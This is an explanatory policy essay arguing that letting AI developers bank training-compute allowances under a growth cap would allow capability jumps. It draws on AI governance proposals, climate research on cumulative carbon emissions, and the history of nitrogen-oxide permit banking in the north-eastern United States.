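# Why banked AI training allowances permit capability jumps that banked emissions permits do not

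## Allowances, banking and proposals to cap the growth of AI

Under emissions trading, also called cap-and-trade, a government caps the total pollution that a group of firms may emit and lets them buy and sell permits to emit it. Most schemes also let firms save unused permits for later years, which is called banking. Banking does little harm for carbon dioxide, because warming depends on total emissions over time and hardly at all on when each tonne is emitted. Since 2023, people worried about the speed of AI development have proposed limits that borrow from climate policy, most of them loosely and one almost clause by clause. If a limit on AI training allowed banking, a developer could hold back for a few years and then use all its saved allowances to train one model far more capable than the rest.

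### How an emissions trading scheme works

The regulator first sets a cap, the total quantity of a pollutant that the covered firms may release in a period, usually a year. It divides the cap into allowances, each permitting a set quantity of emissions, such as one tonne of carbon dioxide, and then auctions them or gives them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which applies the whole system to AI, describes two common formulas for giving them away. Under grandfathering, a firm receives allowances for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Under benchmarking, it receives allowances equal to its current output (tonnes of steel, for instance) multiplied by an emissions rate that the regulator regards as good practice. Governments give up the auction revenue because firms that had to pay for every tonne might move to a country with laxer rules.

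At the end of the period, each firm must surrender one allowance for every tonne it emitted, and the surrendered allowances are cancelled. A firm with too few allowances faces a heavy penalty, so it will buy spare ones from another firm.

In a hypothetical example, a power station and a cement works share an emissions cap that falls from 100 tonnes in the first year to 80 in the second. The regulator splits the allowances equally between them. Only the power station can cut its emissions cheaply.

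| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap (allowances issued) | 100 | 80 |
| Power station receives / emits | 50 / 30 | 40 / 35 |
| Cement works receives / emits | 50 / 60 | 40 / 55 |
| Power station sells to cement works | 10 | 15 |
| Power station banks | 10 | 0 |
| Total emissions | 90 | 90 |

In the first year the power station has 20 allowances left over. It sells ten and banks ten. In the second year it holds 50, needs 35 and sells the rest. The two firms together emit 90 tonnes in that second year, ten more than the year's cap, and neither has broken a rule. Over both years they emit 180 tonnes, which is the number of allowances the regulator issued. Banking therefore allows emissions in a single year to exceed that year's cap, but the running total of emissions still cannot exceed the running total of allowances.

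Whether the timing of emissions matters depends on the pollutant. Some pollutants cause cumulative harm, which depends only on the total that firms release. Warming from carbon dioxide is close to this. Others cause flow harm, which depends on how much firms release in a given period, so ten extra tonnes in one year do damage that ten fewer the year before cannot make up for.

### Units for AI

A scheme of this kind needs a quantity to measure, and for AI the usual candidate is computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls "compute" an umbrella term whose meaning shifts with the context. Here the relevant quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Bornstein and Bedi put the training compute of the most advanced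 language models, as of January 2026, at close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

People express numbers of that size in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Growth of 0.2 OOM a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, which is an increase of about 58%.

A growth cap is a rule that lets AI training or capability rise only at a set rate. Its permitted path is the largest model the rule would allow each year if nobody had banked any allowances. The problem with banking concerns frontier capability, which is what the most capable existing model can do. A jump here means a step between successive frontier models that is larger than the growth cap's yearly step.

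### A growth cap modelled on the 2°C target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 essay, is the simplest published proposal for a growth cap. It proposes that humanity keep the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 to 2050. The cap is modeled on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target, which the essay presents as useful because it is a single measurable goal that people with different policies and reasons could support. The 0.2 figure came from the AI researcher Jaime Sevilla.

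The essay fixes the starting point at 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022. It chose a date already past on purpose: if the count began on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall. The ceiling C for year t is then

log₁₀ C = 24 + 0.2 × (t − 2022)

which gives 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, 1.58 × 10²⁴ in 2023, 6.31 × 10²⁴ in 2026, 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032. At the time, by the essay's reading of the data, training runs were growing by 0.5 OOM a year, a little more than threefold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 with an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, would have had to wait until March 2029. A model of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to wait until 2037, so the frontier of early 2026 stood at something like 160 times that year's ceiling. Nobody is going to meet the target as written. It remains the clearest worked example of what a growth cap would look like.

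A cap on raw FLOP would be easy to get around, so the essay suggests a corrected count called the effective training footprint. A model's footprint includes that of any earlier model it was built on. If several models are joined into one system, their footprints are added together. If a new method reaches the same test scores with a third of the computation, the footprint of every model trained with it triples. This last rule matters most because it shifts what is capped from computation towards capability.

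The climate analogy is weaker than it looks, though. One commenter on the essay objected that climate targets do not come with a fixed temperature rise per decade. The 2°C target sets a level of warming and leaves the path to it open, which is one reason it is compatible with banking, whereas the AI target sets the path itself. The idea of a common rallying point comes from climate policy, but the structure does not. The AI target also creates no allowances. Its ceiling applies to every model alike, so a developer that trains nothing in 2023 earns no credit for 2024. Banking becomes a question only when somebody turns the ceiling into a quantity that each developer owns and may use up.

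### Caps on research compute, and permits to build

A later proposal comes nearer to that. The June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against short pauses because they stop progress before anyone knows enough to use the time well. It recommends moving slowly through what it calls critical windows, the ranges of capability where preparation does the most good. It mainly proposes a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research and development in a given year, with a progressive tax just below the cap. The cap could rise over time, and a company could get a larger one if the regulator approved its safety case.

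The essay adds a limit on any single training run as a backstop. It estimates that final training runs take only about a tenth of a company's research compute, although this estimate rests mainly on one laboratory in one year. Even without banked allowances, a company could therefore make a run about ten times larger than usual by putting its entire yearly quota into it. That increase is one order of magnitude (OOM), equal to five years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

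The essay questions emissions trading as a model for AI. It argues that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a firm emits it, whereas a FLOP used for frontier research is not interchangeable with a FLOP used in a start-up. This objection to trade between firms also applies to transfers between years, which the essay does not discuss. The computation that trains five modest models over five years may not be interchangeable with the same computation used to train one.

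Another risk the essay describes is overhang, its word for chips and research results that accumulate while a rule keeps developers from using them in a more capable model. The longer a slowdown lasts, the easier it becomes to exceed the ceiling and the more a defector stands to gain. Overhang differs from a banked allowance in that it supplies the physical means for a large step in capability rather than the legal right to take it.

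The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* includes tradable permits in its recommended course, Plan A. Under this plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. They cap the production of computing hardware and robots at fourfold growth a year (0.6 orders of magnitude). In a passage quoted by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, governments auction permits to build compute or robots, holders may trade them freely, and the revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The three economists regard this arrangement as a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They add that it is harder to dodge than an ordinary tax because a company has to buy the permit before it builds anything.

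The Plan A passage contains no rule on saving permits, and saving would mean something different under that plan. Each permit lets its holder build a machine that then runs for years, so a company that saved its permits would get its machines later and lose the use of them in the meantime. A cap on hardware also doesn't limit how much of that hardware goes into any one model, so it would need a further rule to keep frontier AI on a set path.

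### The scheme that copies banking

Bornstein and Bedi adopt banking from emissions schemes. Their framework gives each large AI company a yearly stock of "AI Allowances", which it may use, sell or bank for future periods. The allowances cover inference, the running of finished models for customers, but not training. Bornstein and Bedi argue that a blanket cap that included development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. The allowances are meant to save energy, cut the resulting emissions and give smaller companies something to sell.

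A company's allocation, A, follows the benchmarking formula A = O × B × C, where O is the number of FLOP the company runs, B is a benchmark for energy use per FLOP, and C is a factor by which the regulator can favour or penalise the company. A company that uses E units of energy per FLOP can run F = A/E operations. If C is 1, a company as efficient as the benchmark can keep running as many operations as it does now, and a company twice as efficient can do so and sell half its allowances. So the scheme pushes companies to use less energy per FLOP but does very little to limit growth, at least until the regulator tightens the benchmark.

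The paper backs the scheme with a small model of one company in one year. The company chooses x, the number of FLOP it uses. More FLOP bring better performance with diminishing returns, and each one costs a. The company therefore maximises −x^(−k) − ax, where k sets how fast the returns diminish, and the best choice is

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

When the company can also sell unused FLOP at a price b, it gives up b in revenue for every FLOP it uses, so a + b replaces a in the formula. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The proof is sound, but the formula for use no longer includes the size of the allowance, so the reduction comes entirely from the price b, which is an assumption.

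They also state that they leave banking out because the model covers a single year. The one AI proposal that copies the banking rule therefore contains no analysis of its effects. In their scheme, this omission may matter little. They are concerned mainly with carbon dioxide from power stations, and banking suits that kind of harm. A company that banks inference allowances can also answer more queries the next year, but it gains no additional right to train a larger model.

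### Limits on level, and the state of the law

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued for a shared measure of progress based on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). He published OpenAI's own figures with the essay and asked developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki gave no value for the first limit and no starting date, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him at once. Altman wrote that shared limits would help keep AI safe and under control.

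These are limits on level. A growth cap allows more room every year, so someone has to decide what happens to the room a developer doesn't use. A level limit adds no room over time, so there is nothing to bank, and a laboratory that stays under it for three years gains no right to exceed it in the fourth. Pachocki does speak of successive limits and of pacing, and the difference from a growth cap would shrink if those limits rose on a timetable.

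Better research methods can still accumulate under a level limit. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, arguing that a limit on finished models does not restrict research. He would rather cap compute. The post itself makes the more technical complaint that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison of scores per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

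No law in force, and no bill on the public record by early December 2026, appears to contain a training allowance that a developer could bank. Rules that mention FLOP use it for another purpose. Bornstein and Bedi point to the European Union's AI Act and to a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025; both used counts of FLOP to decide which models to watch. A developer takes on duties by crossing such a threshold but earns no credit for staying below it.

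The newer American proposals regulate other quantities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, gives its length as 14 days at Anthropic and 60 to 90 days in the proposed law. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Its alternatives are a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. A company cannot bank a waiting period, and giving customers 80% of its compute one year does not entitle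 it to give them 60% the next. However, the group warns that during a full pause companies might generate training data early and store it for later use, a form of banking that no allowance rule would catch.

### The argument in outline

Bankable training allowances are hypothetical for now, and no single paper makes the case against them, though the parts of that case exist separately. The first premise below applies the arithmetic of emissions permits for power stations and cement works to FLOP. The second draws on *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, which treats a limit on training runs as a direct brake because capability tracks total compute so closely. The third comes from the purpose of a growth cap, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes as slowing the advance of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

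1. If developers may bank training allowances, one of them can save several years' worth and spend it on a single model above the permitted path.
2. More training compute buys more capability, so that model would be a jump in frontier capability.
3. The risk that a growth cap exists to limit depends on how capable the frontier model is and how quickly developers got there, and low use of compute in earlier years does not offset it.

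A cap on AI growth that lets developers bank training allowances also allows the capability jumps it was meant to prevent, whereas banking carbon dioxide permits leaves the harm from emissions roughly unchanged.

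## Why the date of a tonne of carbon dioxide hardly matters

The case for letting firms bank carbon dioxide permits rests on the finding that warming follows total emissions to date. Climate modellers published this finding in 2009, and carbon budgets now rely on it. But it is an approximation, and the larger its errors, the weaker the case for banking.

### Warming and total emissions

In its simplest form the relation is

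warming = k × total CO₂ emitted

where k is a constant with the cumbersome name of transient climate response to cumulative emissions. In its Sixth Assessment Report the IPCC (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the United Nations) gave a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at the best estimate makes 1.08°C of warming from carbon dioxide alone. Climate papers often count only the carbon in the gas. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO₂, so the same k is 1.65°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon.

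Allen, Frame, Huntingford and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, found that the peak warming from a given total of carbon emissions was "remarkably insensitive" to the timing of the emissions and to their peak rate. They concluded that targets for total emissions would be more robust to scientific uncertainty than targets for yearly emissions or for the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. In the same year, Matthews, Gillett, Stott and Zickfeld expressed the relation as a single ratio of warming to total emissions in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*. A later paper, *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization*, found that within any one model the ratio holds steady up to about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon and over periods from a decade to several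 centuries.

*Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020) separates two properties that the constant-ratio formula combines. Proportionality means that a graph of warming against total emissions is a straight line. Path independence means that the graph is the same however emissions are spread over time, even if the line bends. Path independence is enough for banking, because it allows a tonne to move from one year to another without changing the outcome.

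An error in k does not weaken the argument either, if it applies equally to both years. In *Role of Earth system processes*, Liddicoat, Andrews and colleagues (2026) switched processes on and off in the UK's main Earth system model. Adding the effects of fire on vegetation raised k by 14.6%, and limiting plant growth by the supply of nitrogen raised it by 9.7%. Changes of that size matter a good deal for estimating how much carbon can still be burned before warming reaches 1.5°C, but very little for choosing between emitting in 2030 and emitting in 2035, because they change the harm from both by about the same proportion.

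### Why the timing nearly cancels out

One reason the date hardly matters is that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In *Path independence of climate and carbon cycle response*, Herrington and Zickfeld (2014) ran simulations to the year 3000, long after emissions had stopped. Between 29% and 63% of the emitted carbon was still in the air by then, and the share was higher when total emissions were larger.

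The temperature stays roughly steady after emissions stop because two effects of similar size offset each other, not only because carbon dioxide persists in the air. The ocean and land keep removing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface. But as the ocean warms, it draws less heat from the surface, which leaves the surface warmer.

MacDougall (2017), in *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets*, worked out a related balance for the years in which emissions continue. If the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles quickly instead of slowly, the ocean has had less time to absorb carbon, so a larger share of each tonne is still in the air and causes more warming. But a fast rise also makes the ocean more efficient at taking up heat, which reduces the warming so far. These effects appear as two terms in the denominator of MacDougall's formula for k. The carbon term varies with 1/√b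 and the heat term with √b, where b is the speed at which the concentration rises.

When the two terms are equal, doubling b multiplies one by 1.41 and the other by 0.71, so their sum rises by only 6%. The denominator also contains terms that do not depend on b, which make the percentage change even smaller. Under present conditions, the two terms are nearly equal. MacDougall found no deeper reason for this and describes it as "a coincidence unique to CO₂".

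A pair of simulations in the same paper shows how much the carbon cycle reduces the effect of emission speed on the carbon budget. With the cycle disconnected, so that all emissions stayed in the air, the budget for 2°C of warming grew by 17% when the yearly rise in carbon dioxide concentration went from 2 to 5 parts per million. With the cycle connected, the same increase changed the budget by 0.3%.

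Not everyone accepts the explanation. A popular version, which the IPCC repeated, is that heat and carbon behave alike because the same mixing carries both down into the ocean. Gillett (2023), in *Warming proportional to cumulative carbon emissions not explained by heat and carbon*, tested this in five Earth system models by abruptly quadrupling the carbon dioxide in the air. The ratio of heat to carbon entering the ocean changed markedly over the run in all five models, and in three of them the land ended up having gained more carbon than the ocean. Yet warming per tonne emitted was roughly constant from about the tenth year. Gillett concludes that the regularity comes from many processes acting together and has no simple cause. This counts against MacDougall's model, which sends a fixed fraction of carbon to the land, but much less against the relation itself, which many models reproduce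 and past observations fit.

### A billion tonnes, five years late

Suppose that a group of firms holds allowances for a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about nine days of the world's emissions at the 2025 rate, and banks them from 2030 until 2035. The final warming from those emissions is k × 1 billion tonnes, or 0.00045°C, whether the firms use the allowances in 2030 or 2035. The ends of the IPCC's range for k give 0.00027°C and 0.00063°C.

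The years in between are slightly cooler. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, combined results from carbon-cycle and climate models and found a median of 10.1 years between an emission and its greatest warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Pieter Tans, a scientist at the Earth System Research Laboratory, told Climate Central (2014) that the response was "more like a step" than a peak. As a simplification, the table shows warming rising steadily for ten years and then staying constant.

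| Year | Warming if emitted in 2030 (millionths of a degree) | Warming if banked and emitted in 2035 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| 2040 | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| 2045 | 450 | 450 | 0 |

The real response is steeper at first, which would make the difference larger and concentrate it in fewer years. The sum of the difference over time hardly depends on the shape of the response. It equals five years of the final warming, or 0.00225 degree-years. So if the firms would otherwise have used the allowances in 2030, the delay slightly benefits the climate.

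### Tests in climate models

k might depend on the route, in which case the relation would fail and this arithmetic would not show it. Zickfeld, Arora and Gillett (2012), in *Is the climate response to CO2 emissions path dependent?*, tested this by putting the same total into the Canadian Earth System Model by four routes. The total was 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly four times what people had emitted by 2019. On the first route, emissions rose until they added up to the total, then stopped abruptly. On the second, they peaked in 2060 and declined to zero by 2270. On the third, they exceeded the total and the excess was then removed from the air. The fourth and most extreme route released everything at once into a pre-industrial atmosphere.

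By 2400 the global temperature no longer depended on the route emissions took. Peak temperature did not depend on the route either, except in the overshoot case, where it depended on the highest cumulative emissions reached. *Is the climate-carbon cycle response to CO2 emissions path dependent?*, the conference version of the work, lists the quantities that did depend on the route: the peak concentration of carbon dioxide, the peak acidity of the surface ocean and the greatest weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation (the current system that carries warm water north). Sea level still depended on the route in 2400.

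Herrington and Zickfeld covered a wider range in a simpler model, with 24 scenarios and five emissions totals from 1,275 to 5,275 billion tonnes of carbon. Temperatures in scenarios with the same total converged once emissions stopped. At the largest total, the world ended up 8.9°C warmer than in 1800, and regional temperatures differed by no more than about 0.2°C between a slow path that peaked at 15.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year and a near-instant release in 2010.

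The relationship between total emissions and warming was not perfectly linear. Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon fell from about 2.0°C in the smallest group to as little as 1.3°C in the largest, and within a group it was a little lower when emissions were faster. Another laboratory's model, which Herrington and Zickfeld cite, gave more warming per tonne at faster rates. The two ocean effects act in opposite directions, so it is not surprising that models disagree about which is stronger.

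*flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) is the newest comparison across many models. It ran ten models with constant emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century, close to the present rate, and compared the results with an older experiment in which emissions climb to between 16 and 22 billion tonnes a year and reach the same total in about 65 years. At 1,000 billion tonnes, the faster path was 0.12°C warmer on average, about 7% of the warming. Ninety years after emissions had stopped, the gap was 0.05°C, or 3%, in the five models with complete runs of both experiments. The models differed from each other by much more, with warming on the constant path ranging from 1.2°C to 2.5°C.

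The 7% is a real departure from path independence at the moment when emissions reach the limit. Winkler, Myneni and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon system state determines warming potential of emissions*, designed simulations to test the proportionality, and Sanderson and colleagues note that they too found more warming per tonne on the steeper path. But all these experiments rearrange the emissions of whole centuries, and a firm that saves an allowance for five years changes the path far less.

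### Where the date does matter

The speed of warming depends on when carbon dioxide is emitted. In Herrington and Zickfeld's runs, faster emissions brought a faster initial rise in temperature, a quicker loss of Arctic sea ice and a deeper weakening of the Atlantic circulation. Banking slows warming while firms save permits and speeds it up when they use them. Sea level also depends on the timing, because the ocean keeps expanding long after the air has stopped warming (Bouttes, Gregory and Lowe, 2013). Delaying emissions slightly reduces sea level rise by any given date, because heat that enters the ocean later has had less time to expand the water.

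Overshoot breaks the relation more seriously. When Sanderson and colleagues also had their models take all the emitted carbon back out of the air, temperatures ended anywhere from 0.7°C below the starting point to 0.5°C above it, even though cumulative net emissions had returned to zero. Permafrost is one reason to doubt that warming would reverse. *Continued permafrost ecosystem carbon loss under net-zero and negative emissions* reports that permafrost keeps losing carbon even while people remove carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC cites only limited evidence for applying k once net emissions turn negative.

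Banking cannot cause this kind of overshoot because total emissions to date never exceed the total allowances issued to date, as with the power station and the cement works. Borrowing from future years would remove that limit and could push emissions above their planned path.

The same limit helps with tipping elements, parts of the climate system that may change abruptly and be hard to restore, such as ice sheets and the Amazon forest. The IPCC judges that such changes become more likely at higher levels of warming, and saved allowances keep warming lower until firms use them. The Atlantic circulation is a harder case because it responds to how fast the climate warms. It never shut down in Herrington and Zickfeld's 24 scenarios, but their model left out meltwater from Greenland. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, which uses a model with an interactive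 ice sheet, suggests that the circulation can recover even with that meltwater. The IPCC has only medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. A small bank of allowances will not determine whether it does. A very large bank that firms spent quickly might contribute to a collapse, and k does not rule that out.

The date of emission does matter for methane, which lasts only about twelve years in the air. MacDougall expects no relation equivalent to carbon dioxide's for other greenhouse gases at their present rates of emission. About 43% of a tonne of methane emitted in 2030 would remain in 2040, compared with about 66% of a tonne emitted in 2035. If temperatures peaked around 2040, banking the permit from 2030 to 2035 would leave about 50% more of that methane in the air at the peak. Timing matters even more for ozone and other pollutants that do their damage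 at peak concentrations.

Delaying emissions usually reduces their discounted damage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the same damage counts for 14% less if it comes five years later. But a tonne emitted in 2035 may do more damage than one emitted in 2030, because the world will be warmer and there will be more to lose. If damage per tonne grows by 2% a year, the reduction shrinks to about 5%. If it grows faster than the discount rate, delay increases the discounted damage, even though final warming is the same.

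A very large bank of unused permits is the hardest case for the claim. Suppose a worldwide cap falls in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to zero over twenty years. Permits are issued for 400 billion tonnes in all, enough for 0.18°C of warming. If firms emit a fifth less than the cap for the first ten years, they bank permits for 60 billion tonnes, and once temperatures have responded, the world is 0.027°C cooler than if firms had emitted up to the cap. If half of that bank is left when the cap reaches zero, firms may legally emit another 30 billion tonnes after emissions were supposed to end. If they do, final warming is still 0.18°C but arrives later, and a government that promised net zero by that date has broken its promise.

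The limit on total emissions may not hold, either. A large stock of saved allowances keeps the price low, which encourages firms to put off building cleaner plants. When the stock runs out, they will have to cut emissions steeply, and they will ask the government for more allowances. If it issues allowances for another 60 billion tonnes, the extra emissions will permanently add 0.027°C of warming, bringing the total to 15% more than the scheme was meant to allow.

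The same thing can happen without any new allowances. In a recession firms may emit less than the cap without trying, and if the rules forbade saving, the surplus allowances would expire. Banking lets firms use each one later to emit a tonne that would otherwise never have been emitted, and k gives the full harm of that tonne.

Banking therefore changes final warming from carbon dioxide little when the total is fixed and firms would have used the allowances anyway. If the 7% gap in Sanderson and colleagues' comparison applied in full to a single billion tonnes, which is a pessimistic assumption, delaying those emissions would change final warming by about 0.00003°C. Banking does alter the speed of warming and the temperature along the way. It would also change final warming by more than a little if firms banked allowances for tens of billions of tonnes that they would otherwise never have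 used.

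## Pollutants whose timing matters, and how regulators restrict saving

Since the 1990s, American regulators have restricted how power stations save permits for nitrogen oxides, while letting many of the same stations save permits for sulphur dioxide freely. Nitrogen oxides come from burning fuel and help to form smog. A smog episode lasts for hours or days, so clean air one summer does not protect people from smog the next.

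### Two schedules with the same total

Suppose a group of firms receives allowances to emit 100 tons of a pollutant in each of two years. The firms can emit 100 tons each year, or they can save half of the first year's allowances and emit 50 tons in the first year and 150 in the second.

| Way of counting harm | 100, then 100 | 50, then 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Total emitted | 200 | 200 |
| Sum of the squares of each year's emissions | 20,000 | 25,000 |
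| Years above a danger line of 120 | 0 | 1 |

Carbon dioxide is close to the first row, because warming depends on cumulative emissions. The sum of squares represents a pollutant for which each extra ton in a year does more harm than the one before. Saving 50 tons cuts the first year's harm by 7,500, from 10,000 to 2,500, but raises the second year's by 12,500, from 10,000 to 22,500. The danger line represents a pollutant that does little damage below some concentration and a great deal above it. Many air quality standards set a limit of this kind, although illness rarely starts at an exact concentration.

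Banking causes this kind of harm when it concentrates emissions in one year, but it can also reduce the harm by evening emissions out. If the regulator had issued 150 allowances in the first year and 50 in the second, firms that saved 50 would have brought the sum of squares down from 25,000 to 20,000. Some saving of this sort is likely under a cap that falls every year.

### When one saved permit should cover one later ton

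Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that when firms can bank and borrow permits one for one across years, they often emit more than is best for society early on and less than is best later. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, extended the analysis to pollutants that do harm both when firms release them and as they build up. They showed that a regulator can achieve the best emissions path for society by setting the right total emissions allowed and the right trading ratio between years.

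A simplified version with two years is enough to see why. Let P₁ and P₂ be the value to firms of emitting one more ton in each year, which is the clean-up cost they avoid. Let r be the interest rate, and let R be the number of tons that a permit saved from the first year covers in the second. Firms will go on saving until a permit is worth the same to them either way:

P₁ = R × P₂ / (1 + r)

Now let H₁ and H₂ be the harm from one more ton emitted in each year, including all the harm it does later, valued at the time of emission. Society does best when firms emit up to the point where a ton's value to them equals its harm, so that P₁ = H₁ and P₂ = H₂. Putting these into the first equation gives the ratio that the regulator should set:

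R = (1 + r) × H₁ / H₂

One-for-one exchange (R = 1) is right only if H₂ is (1 + r) times H₁, meaning that the harm from an extra ton grows at the rate of interest. A purely cumulative pollutant whose damage all lies in the future meets this condition exactly. If a ton will do $100 of damage in 2080 whether firms emit it this year or next, that damage will be one year closer next year, so its discounted value will be higher by a factor of 1 + r. Greenhouse gases meet the condition only approximately. Leiby and Rubin's ratio for them depends on how the damage from the accumulated gas changes over time and on how fast the gas decays.

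Smog need not meet the condition. If an extra ton does the same harm in either summer, R should be 1 + r. At 5% interest, a saved permit should then cover 1.05 tons, and a firm that borrows a permit should return 1.05. Under one-for-one exchange, the firm returns only one, so it gains by emitting now and cleaning up later, which is the pattern Kling and Rubin found. But if an extra ton does 2.1 times as much harm in the second summer, perhaps because the weather is hotter or emissions are already high, R should be 0.5, and a firm should give up two saved permits for each ton.

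The regulator has to set R before knowing how hot the second summer will be. A danger line is harder to handle, because no fixed ratio keeps emissions below it. At two for one, the firms in the table could use their 50 saved permits to emit 25 extra tons in the second year, for a total of 125, above the line of 120. If they had emitted nothing in the first year and saved all 100 permits, they could emit 150 tons. A direct limit of 120 tons on the year's emissions would apply no matter how many permits they had saved.

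### Two for one in the north-eastern United States

Ground-level ozone, a main ingredient of summer smog, forms when nitrogen oxides react with organic vapours in sunlight. The Ozone Transport Commission's *NOx Budget Program 1999-2002 Progress Report* (2003) links it to worse asthma, respiratory illness, permanent lung damage and lower crop yields. The commission, a body of north-eastern states set up under a 1990 law, began a trading scheme in May 1999. The scheme covered power stations and other large combustion plants from May to September. Each allowance permitted one ton of nitrogen oxides, and firms could bank unused allowances.

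The states feared that firms would use many banked allowances in a single season, probably the worst one, since hot weather raises both electricity demand and ozone levels. But they also wanted firms to have some reserve for events such as a months-long nuclear plant shutdown, when fuel-burning plants have to make up the difference. Their compromise was called progressive flow control. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which kept the scheme's accounts, reviews it in detail in *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004).

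Flow control began once the bank exceeded 10% of the season's regional cap, which the scheme called a budget. The states chose 10% after estimating how much extra fossil fuel generation a loss of nuclear power might require. Above that level, firms could use only part of their saved allowances at full value in the next season and had to surrender two of the rest for each ton.

EPA gives an example with a budget of 300,000 allowances and a bank of 35,000, or 11.7% of the budget. Ten per cent of the budget is 30,000 allowances, which is 86% of the bank, so 86% of each firm's saved allowances keep their full value. A firm with 1,000 saved allowances can cover 860 tons with the first 860 and another 70 tons with the remaining 140, for a total of 930 tons.

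The same rule gives the largest possible spike. If the bank holds S allowances and the budget is B, the first 0.1B count in full and the others count for half, so the whole bank can cover

(S + 0.1B) / 2

tons in one season. In EPA's example that is 32,500 tons. If the bank grew to 40% of the budget, firms could lawfully emit 25% more than the budget in one summer, compared with 40% more under unrestricted banking. Flow control therefore made a spike more expensive but set no upper limit on its size.

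Some of the bank's initial stock came from credits that firms had earned by cutting emissions before the scheme began. The bank then grew because firms kept emitting less than the budget.

| Season | Saved allowances at the start | Share usable at full value | Allowances surrendered at two for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 78,746 | 27% | 14,809 |

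By the end of 2002 the bank held 94,163 allowances, over 40% of a season's budget. Emissions had stayed below the budget in every season, without the feared spike. Too much else was changing at the time for EPA to credit flow control with this, and it concluded that the rule had little effect on emissions.

A larger federal scheme was about to replace the regional one, and the states planned to cancel many of the old allowances without compensation. Firms that would lose their allowances anyway had little reason not to surrender two for a ton. EPA attributed about 90% of the two-for-one surrenders to this, so the last column of the table is mostly not evidence that the rule was restraining firms. The rest involved only about 2,600 allowances, less than 0.5% of all the allowances firms surrendered from 2000 to 2002. The median transaction among these was six allowances, and the firms may have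 found it too much trouble to look for a better price.

Firms incurred this penalty in years when the region was comfortably under its budget and the danger the rule was meant to prevent was absent. EPA called the practical effect "somewhat arbitrary" and found some sign that smaller participants fared worse. Industrial plants produced nearly 6% of the emissions but accounted for about a quarter of the 2,600 allowances, although only seven of the 39 plants were involved.

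### What happened on the worst days

Flow control applied to a whole season, whereas the federal ozone standard covers eight hours. A firm could stay within its seasonal allowances and still emit heavily on the hottest afternoon of the year, when a power station is most likely to be running at full capacity. EPA reports that some analysts opposed flow control for this reason, and cites Alexander Farrell's work on what he called temporal hotspots, times when a trading scheme allows emissions to bunch together.

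Peak emissions still fell. Among the power stations with daily records, average daily emissions in 2002 were about 30% lower than in 1997 and 1998, and emissions on the peak day fell by nearly as much. The 2002 peak was almost as low as an average day before the scheme. EPA attributed this to the seasonal budget, which led firms to fit controls to coal-fired units that run most of the time. Those controls reduce emissions on hot days as well as mild ones. But this before-and-after comparison includes no region outside the scheme, so it can't separate the budget's effect from other changes. It is even weaker evidence that restricting the bank lowered the peaks, since firms never tried to spend much of the bank.

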